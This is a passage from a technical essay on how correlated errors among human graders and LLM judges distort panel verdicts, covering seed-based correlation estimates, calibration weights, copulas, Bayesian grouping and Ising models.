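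Kohli also compared the models with people. For ten human annotators, the estimated effective number was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the data set. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same data. This suggests that people err more independently than models do, but the estimate is probably too favourable to people. The annotators' own majority was the answer key, so a mistake that most of them made didn't count as a mistake. Kohli also drew the ten labels for each item at random from the pool of 100 instead of following individual annotators, which hides any habits that particular people share. The annotators also weren't specialists judging long technical answers.

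The finding about developers gives analysts a reason, though only by analogy, not to assume that graders from different universities err independently. Researchers had hoped the same of models from different companies. Whether graders check the same things and share the same beliefs matters more than where they work.

### Measuring the correlation with seed answers

An analyst can measure the correlation on a human panel if every grader judges the same seed answers without discussing them. The analyst marks each verdict as right or wrong and counts, for each pair of graders, how many seeds both got wrong. The general formula for two graders with error rates r₁ and r₂ is

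ρ = (share both get wrong − r₁r₂) / √(r₁(1 − r₁)r₂(1 − r₂))

Suppose that two graders judge 100 incorrect seed answers. Each wrongly passes 20, including ten that both pass. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be four, so ρ is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.375. If ρ also averages 0.375 over all pairs on a panel of five, the panel is equivalent to two independent graders. The analyst then repeats the calculation for the correct seeds.

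To check whether the result could be due to chance, the analyst can shuffle each grader's errors among the seeds many times and recalculate the average correlation. Kohli shuffled errors only among items of similar difficulty, so that difficulty alone couldn't account for the result. The average correlation after shuffling was 0.06, far below the observed 0.391.

The answer key has to be more accurate here than for most other purposes, because a mistake in it makes every grader who marked that answer correctly look wrong together. Suppose that nine graders are each right 90% of the time and err independently, but the key is wrong for 4% of the seeds. Their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.21, and the panel will seem equivalent to 3.3 independent graders instead of nine. A faulty key does more damage when the graders are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly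 reversing up to 10% of their reference labels hardly changed their estimate, but their judges were right only about 63% of the time.

If the people who write the answer key have the same blind spots as the graders, the panel will look more independent than it is. When everyone overlooks the same flaw, the key doesn't count the graders' shared mistake as an error.

Even with a perfect key, estimating the correlation between graders' errors requires many seeds. For two graders who err independently, the standard error of the measured correlation is about 1/√N for N seeds, which is 0.26 with 15 seeds and 0.10 with 100. Averaging over many pairs reduces the standard error, but not by enough when a few hard seeds account for most of the shared errors. Kohli's estimate stabilized only after 200 to 300 items.

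With 15 seeds, a single seed can determine the measured correlation between graders' errors. If all nine graders miss one flawed seed and make no other mistakes, the correlation is 1 and the panel appears to provide no more information than one grader. If the analyst had chosen an easier seed, there would be no errors and no correlation to calculate. An analyst with only a few seeds will learn more from asking the graders why they missed that one than from calculating the correlation.

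## What correlated errors do to calibration weights, and the available repairs

In the classical model, a grader's weight is her calibration score times her information score, both computed from her own record on the seeds. The formula doesn't measure whether two graders get the same answers wrong, so three graders who learned a topic from the same review article and would judge every answer alike each get full weight.

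### Three graders with one source

Suppose these three graders each give an answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, and a fourth, who learned the topic elsewhere, gives it 0.1. All four are right 90% of the time and did equally well on the seeds, so they have equal weights. Half of all answers are correct. The three always err together, and the fourth errs independently of them. The three opinions therefore count as one, and the fourth exactly offsets it, so the probability that the answer is correct should be 0.5.

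| Rule | Three counted separately | Three counted as one |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | accept, 3 to 1 | tie |
| Linear pool | (3 × 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Multiplying the odds | 9³/9 = 81 to 1, or 0.99 | 0.50 |

Wilson notes that most mathematical methods of combining experts assume that the experts are independent. Multiplying the odds is one such method, and when experts' errors are correlated, it can make the analyst nearly certain of an answer that is as likely to be wrong as right. The linear pool does less harm, because extra copies of an opinion can't push an average above the opinion itself.

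Copies of one grader pull the average away from a grader who disagrees with them. If one grader gives 0.9 and another gives 0.1, their equally weighted average is 0.50. With three copies in total of the first grader, the average rises to 0.70, and with nine it rises to 0.82, although the extra copies add no evidence.

Real graders seldom share everything. Suppose that on a fraction ρ of answers the three repeat one common judgement, and on the rest they judge independently. Their errors then have a correlation of ρ, and when all three pass an answer that the fourth fails, the odds that it is correct are

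(1/9) × [0.9ρ + 0.9³(1 − ρ)] / [0.1ρ + 0.1³(1 − ρ)]

| Correlation between the three graders' errors | Probability that the answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.1 raises the chance that the three are wrong from about 1% to 12%. The linear pool gives 0.70 whatever the correlation, which is correct only when ρ is about 0.37. That figure is too low when ρ is smaller and too high when ρ is larger.

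Unequal calibration scores don't correct for the copies either. The three copies share one score because they gave the same answers, so the fourth grader outweighs them only if her score is more than three times theirs. If all four are perfectly calibrated and there are many seeds, that happens one time in six, and whether it happens depends on luck with the seeds, not on the answer in dispute.

### A misconception that no seed tests

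The analyst could at least discover these three graders' shared errors from the seeds. A shared error that never shows up on the seeds is worse. Suppose five graders are each right 90% of the time on ordinary answers, with independent errors, but three of them believe a published result that is wrong. One target in ten depends on that result, and none of the seeds do.

All five look equally good on the seeds, so an analyst who assumes independence will expect their majority to be right 99% of the time. But the three are always wrong on the affected targets and outvote the other two, so the panel is right on only 89% of targets, slightly less often than either outsider alone. Calibration weights don't help, because all five get equal weights. If an affected answer is wrong and both outsiders recognize the error, the pooled probability that the answer is correct is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.58,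 and the answer passes.

The analyst gets no warning from either rule. Three-to-two splits rise from 8% of answers on the seeds to 15% on the targets, but harder targets would have the same effect. With 60 targets, that is about nine splits instead of five. If all five graders believed the result, there would be no extra splits.

More seeds would help only slowly. If one answer in ten depends on the false result, 15 representative seeds will all miss it 21% of the time. If one answer in 50 does, they will all miss it 74% of the time. A single seed that exposes the mistake also barely changes anyone's weight. A grader who is 90% sure of every verdict and gets one of 15 seeds wrong has a calibration score of 0.65 if the analyst counts all her verdicts in one group. A second mistake raises her score to 0.68, because she should expect 1.5 mistakes in 15. To learn anything from that seed, the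 analyst has to compare graders and see that the same three people missed it.

In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke gives his standard reply to people who doubt that seeds can represent targets. He asks whether they would give equal weight on the targets to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seeds and one who was massively overconfident. Few people would. The reply works well for overconfidence, a habit that tends to appear on any question, but a false belief about one result appears only on questions that depend on that result.

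### What the cut-off and the pool's own score catch

The optimized cut-off is one of two features of the classical model that offer some protection against correlated errors. If, as Cooke argues, the few experts it keeps always covered what the others had to say, the cut-off would remove redundant graders.

The cut-off removes experts according to their calibration scores, regardless of how much they overlap. Exact copies have the same score, so they are kept or removed together. Suppose three near-copies score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and an independent grader scores 0.3. As the analyst raises the cut-off, the independent grader is removed first. No cut-off keeps her and just one of the three, which is the combination the panel needs. If the optimization keeps only the grader with 0.8, it removes the redundancy but also the only independent second opinion. The cut-off can produce the right panel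 only if the independent grader happens to score higher than the copies the analyst wants to remove.

Analysts also check how much a result depends on each expert by removing them one at a time. This check can make a result look more robust than it is. Suppose three graders who share a source face one dissenter. Removing any one of the three lowers the pool only from 0.70 to 0.63, and the answer still passes. Removing the dissenter raises the pool to 0.90. But removing all three together would lower it to 0.1. An analyst who suspects that a group shares a source should therefore test the result with the whole group removed.

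As a second protection, the analyst can score the pool on the seeds as if it were an expert. If several experts err together on the seeds, the pool errs with them and its calibration score falls. The performance-weighted pool scored below 0.05 in three of the 58 panels in Cooke's table. A score that low is a reason not to rely on the pool, but it doesn't show whether the experts shared their errors or were each badly calibrated on their own.

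Correlated experts can still produce a good pool. The eight experts on the nuclear dispersion panel were strongly correlated, yet Kallen and Cooke report that the pool with item weights had a calibration score of 0.9 on the seed questions, compared with 0.13 for the best single expert.

The pool's score is a slow way to detect copies among graders. In the panel of three copies and one independent grader, the pool gives its verdict a 90% probability when all four agree, and that verdict is right 99% of the time. When the fourth disagrees, the pool gives its verdict a 70% probability, but it is right only half the time. If the seeds turned out exactly as expected, the pool would score 0.35 with 15 seeds and 0.0009 with 100. Even with 100 seeds, the low score wouldn't show that the panel contains copies, because most of the discrepancy comes from the unanimous verdicts, where the pool's probability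 is too low.

A more informative check is to count how often the three are right when they agree and the fourth dissents. They are right 99% of the time if all four err independently and 50% if the three are copies. In a panel with copies, such splits occur on 18% of seeds, or fewer than three in 15, so even this count needs a long test. Because it uses the same seeds, it also can't reveal a misconception that they don't cover.

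### Correcting for correlation in the formula

Statisticians have tried to put the correlation into the combination itself. In 1996, Jouini and Clemen proposed doing this with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen amount of dependence. If expert i gives an unknown quantity θ the density hᵢ and the cumulative distribution Hᵢ, the combined density is proportional to

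c[1 − H₁(θ), …, 1 − Hₘ(θ)] × h₁(θ) × … × hₘ(θ)

Without the copula term c, this would simply multiply the experts' densities as if they were independent. The copula discounts their agreement.

Kallen and Cooke tried the method on two panels, using a copula with a single parameter. To set it, they used the average correlation over all pairs of experts. The table has the calibration score and then the information score for each method:

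| Method | Nuclear dispersion, 8 experts | Office rents, 5 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Copula | 0.0001 and 2.53 | 0.02 and 1.38 |
| Equal weighting | 0.15 and 0.89 | 0.12 and 0.21 |
| Classical model, global weights | 0.36 and 1.24 | 0.33 and 0.86 |

The copula's distributions were far too narrow. The method still multiplies densities, so a value that one expert rules out is ruled out for the whole panel. It also corrects only for dependence, not for each expert's own overconfidence. In the rent panel, its combined score was slightly higher than equal weighting's (0.028 against 0.025), but only because its high information score made up for poor calibration.

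This copula also assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated, which is false in the case of three against one. The average correlation there is 0.5, since three pairs have a correlation of 1 and three have 0. Four graders with that average are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. Multiplying each grader's log-odds by 1.6/4 = 0.4 to match gives odds of 81^0.4 = 5.8, or a probability of 0.85. That is less overconfident than 0.99, but the three still outweigh the dissenter, because treating all pairs alike gives the dissenter no extra weight for being independent. Kallen and Cooke expected better results from a different copula that lets each pair have its own correlation, which for a panel of nine means estimating 36 correlations.

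Another approach keeps the linear pool and changes the weights. Ganguly (2017), in *Mathematical Aggregation of Probabilistic Expert Judgements*, chose weights that minimize the mean squared error of the pool, so an expert whose errors are highly correlated with the others' gets the least weight. If the four graders' errors are equally large, and those of the three have a correlation of ρ with one another and 0 with the fourth's, the standard formula for such weights gives each of the three 1/(1 + 2ρ) times the fourth's weight. With ρ = 0.9, the pool falls from 0.70 to 0.51.

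This repairs the three-against-one case almost completely if the analyst knows ρ. In practice the adjustment may be small. Ganguly applied the method to four experts' judgements about tests on an ageing bridge, and in one test their weights ranged only from 0.20 to 0.29. The method also assumes that the experts' judgements are unbiased, so it doesn't allow for a misconception they share.

### Grouping experts before combining them

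Instead of estimating a correlation for every pair, the analyst can sort experts into groups and limit each group's influence. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, built a model that does this with the same data as the classical model, namely three quantiles per question and a set of seeds. It has four steps:

1. The analyst groups the experts by their answers to the seeds. Each expert's medians, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, become the coordinates of a point, so ten seeds place the experts in a ten-dimensional space. An algorithm merges the nearest experts into groups until the analyst stops it.
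2. The analyst turns each expert's quantiles into a full distribution whose spread can differ above and below the median.
3. The seeds show how overconfident each expert is, and the analyst widens the distribution accordingly.
4. The analyst combines the experts within each group and then combines the groups.

The third step can change the combined range a great deal. In a panel of four experts on children's health insurance, 58% of the true seed values fell outside the experts' 90% ranges, which should have missed only 10%. One target question was the rate of adolescent check-ups in 2020. One expert was nearly certain it would exceed 30, while the other three expected about 20 and put it below 30. The dissenter had missed 80% of the seeds, and after the correction their range overlapped the others'. The combined 90% range was 8 to 42, compared with 10 to 26 in the classical model.

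Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, applied the model to a panel of 14 experts on volcanic eruptions in Iceland. The algorithm put twelve of them into three groups of four and each of the other two in a group alone. If the groups counted equally, each of those two would have a fifth of the influence, four times as much as any other expert. The classical model instead gave all the weight to three of the other twelve.

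On held-out seeds, Hartley and French's Bayesian model had higher calibration scores than the classical model but lower information scores. On the two scores combined, the classical model performed well, and the Bayesian model beat it only in some studies. It is also unclear how much the grouping contributed, because widening the ranges of overconfident experts would by itself raise the calibration score. Hartley and French left a comparison with and without that step to later research.

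Grouping experts by their answers rather than their errors also has a weakness. Experts who know the subject will give similar answers close to the truth, so the algorithm will put them in one group. An expert who is wrong will fall outside it and gain influence. Widening that expert's range limits the damage, but in the eruption study the model left the medians almost unchanged, so a bad estimate would have barely changed.

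Applying this to graders would take some work, since the model is for quantiles, not yes-or-no verdicts. An analyst could group graders by their verdicts on the seeds, but with only 15 seeds, many groups would arise by chance. Two independent graders who are each right 90% of the time agree on all 15 about 5% of the time and differ at most once about 22% of the time. In a panel of nine such graders, about two of the 36 pairs would agree on every seed, and about eight would differ at most once.

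The grouping also can't detect a misconception that the seeds don't test. Hartley and French argue that experts who share knowledge will reveal it on the seeds, and that if they don't, there is little risk on the targets. They add that this holds only if seeds and targets come from the same domain. For graders, a shared domain isn't enough, because the seeds for the panel of five could cover the right field and still leave out the one false result that three graders believe.

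### Ising models of which graders agree

The most general repair uses the pattern of agreement itself. Balasubramanian and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics, where it describes magnets whose atoms tend to line up with one another. Here each judge's vote J is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ reflects how readily judge j passes an answer, and the coupling Wⱼₖ reflects how strongly judges j and k tend to pass the same answers.

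If the couplings between judges are the same for correct and incorrect answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the redundancy. If the couplings differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agree, because a pair's agreement is then itself evidence about whether the answer is correct.

Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that in some situations of this second kind, a rule that assumes independence keeps making mistakes however many judges the analyst adds. A numerical case shows why. Suppose that half of the answers are correct and that there are very many judges:

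- For an incorrect answer, the judges vote almost independently and 30% of them pass it.
- For a correct answer, the judges fall in line with one another. Four times in five, 90% of them pass it. One time in five, they line up the wrong way and only 10% pass it.

Each judge is better than chance, being right on 70% of incorrect answers and 74% of correct ones. But a fifth of the correct answers are passed by only 10% of the judges, so a majority vote rejects them, as does a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent. Adding judges only makes these errors more certain. A rule that uses the size of the larger side, regardless of whether that side passed or rejected the answer, makes almost no mistakes. It grades an answer as correct if the larger side has about 90% of the votes and incorrect if it has about 70%.

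The theorem proves that such situations are possible, but not that panels of scientists are ever in one. In this example, the better rule accepts answers that nine in ten judges rejected. An analyst would need overwhelming evidence about how those judges behave before accepting such answers.

The evidence from language models is more practical. Ten models from four developers judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The researchers estimated every quantity from the votes alone, without an answer key, and then measured the share of items each rule got right:

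| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 0.804 | 0.695 | 0.561 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 0.820 | 0.694 | 0.737 |
| Ising, same couplings for both kinds of item | 0.899 | 0.780 | 0.806 |
| Ising, separate couplings | 0.912 | 0.792 | 0.801 |

The gains over the weighted vote were between six and ten percentage points. Nearly all of them came from the simpler Ising model, which is still a weighted vote. Letting the couplings differ added about one point on two tasks and lost half a point on the third. Correcting the weights for redundancy therefore mattered much more here than treating agreement itself as evidence.

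These results needed 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. Cooke writes in *Building on Foundations* that a typical expert panel has about ten members who assess up to 100 quantities. If nine graders each spent half an hour on every answer, judging the 2,500 items behind the relevance result would take them a combined 11,250 hours.

With fewer answers, there is too little data to estimate the model. For nine graders, the version with separate couplings has 91 unknowns, because each grader and each of the 36 pairs needs one number for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, and the share of correct answers is also unknown. A panel with 60 targets and 15 seeds has only 75 answers. Using fewer graders doesn't solve this, because three graders can produce only eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, and the model would still have 13 unknowns.

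An analyst also couldn't safely borrow couplings from another task. The judge models were nearly independent on bad summaries and strongly coupled on good ones, but on toxicity they were only slightly more coupled for harmless comments than for toxic ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest starting with a model that treats judges as independent and adding couplings only if the judges agree more often than it predicts. With 75 answers, a panel of scientists would rarely have enough data to justify adding couplings.

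### Choosing and briefing the graders

An analyst who can't measure the correlation can still try to reduce it before anyone votes. In the panel of five, the false result did its damage because three members believed it. The table has the panel's accuracy under majority agreement if fewer members believe it and the others are still right 90% of the time:

| Members who believe the false result | Right on affected targets | Right on all targets |
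|---|---|---|
| Three | 0% | 89% |
| Two | 73% | 97% |
| One | 95% | 99% |

Replacing one believer has a large effect because it breaks up a voting majority. Even a replacement who guessed at random would raise the panel's accuracy from 89% to 92%. The replacement can therefore be a somewhat weaker grader from a neighbouring field, as long as that person learned the subject from different sources.

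Calibration weights can cancel this benefit. Suppose two specialists believe the false result and the other three members come from neighbouring fields. On the seed questions, the specialists are right 90% of the time and the outsiders 80%, and all five are perfectly calibrated. If the outsiders all see that an affected answer is wrong, a majority vote rejects it three to two. In the classical model, the specialists have nearly twice the information score of the outsiders, so the weighted pool gives the answer a 0.59 probability of being correct. Log-odds weights also favour the wrong answer. The specialists earned their extra weight on seed questions that their misconception didn't affect.

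Deciding which graders count as different is harder. The best evidence again comes from language models, and it is mixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues found an average coupling of 0.32 between Anthropic's models on summaries, compared with 0.11 between models from different developers. On relevance, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38, so choosing models from different developers would have reduced coupling very little.

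For scientists, the analyst can look at who trained them, whom they publish with and which methods they use. Hartley and French considered asking experts what knowledge they share, but doubt that experts can always tell. Graders may find it easier to name the source they relied on for each verdict. If they must do so, the analyst can see when three of them cite the same review article and count those three as one opinion on that answer, without estimating any correlation.

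Checklists address mistakes that graders share because they all skip the same step. Most of the scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, for example, did not check citations. Suppose that each of five graders misses 90% of fabricated citations without a checklist and 20% with one, and that the misses are independent. The checklist would then reduce the share of answers that a majority passes from 99% to 6%, among answers whose only fault is a fabricated citation.

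A checklist can include only faults that its author has thought of, so it won't expose a false result that the whole field believes. It can also make graders more alike if they stop looking for anything that isn't on it. An analyst might try to avoid that, and save time, by having one grader check the references and another the calculations. But under majority agreement, a grader who found a fabricated citation would be outvoted four to one, so the analyst would have to show that grader's finding to the other four before they vote.
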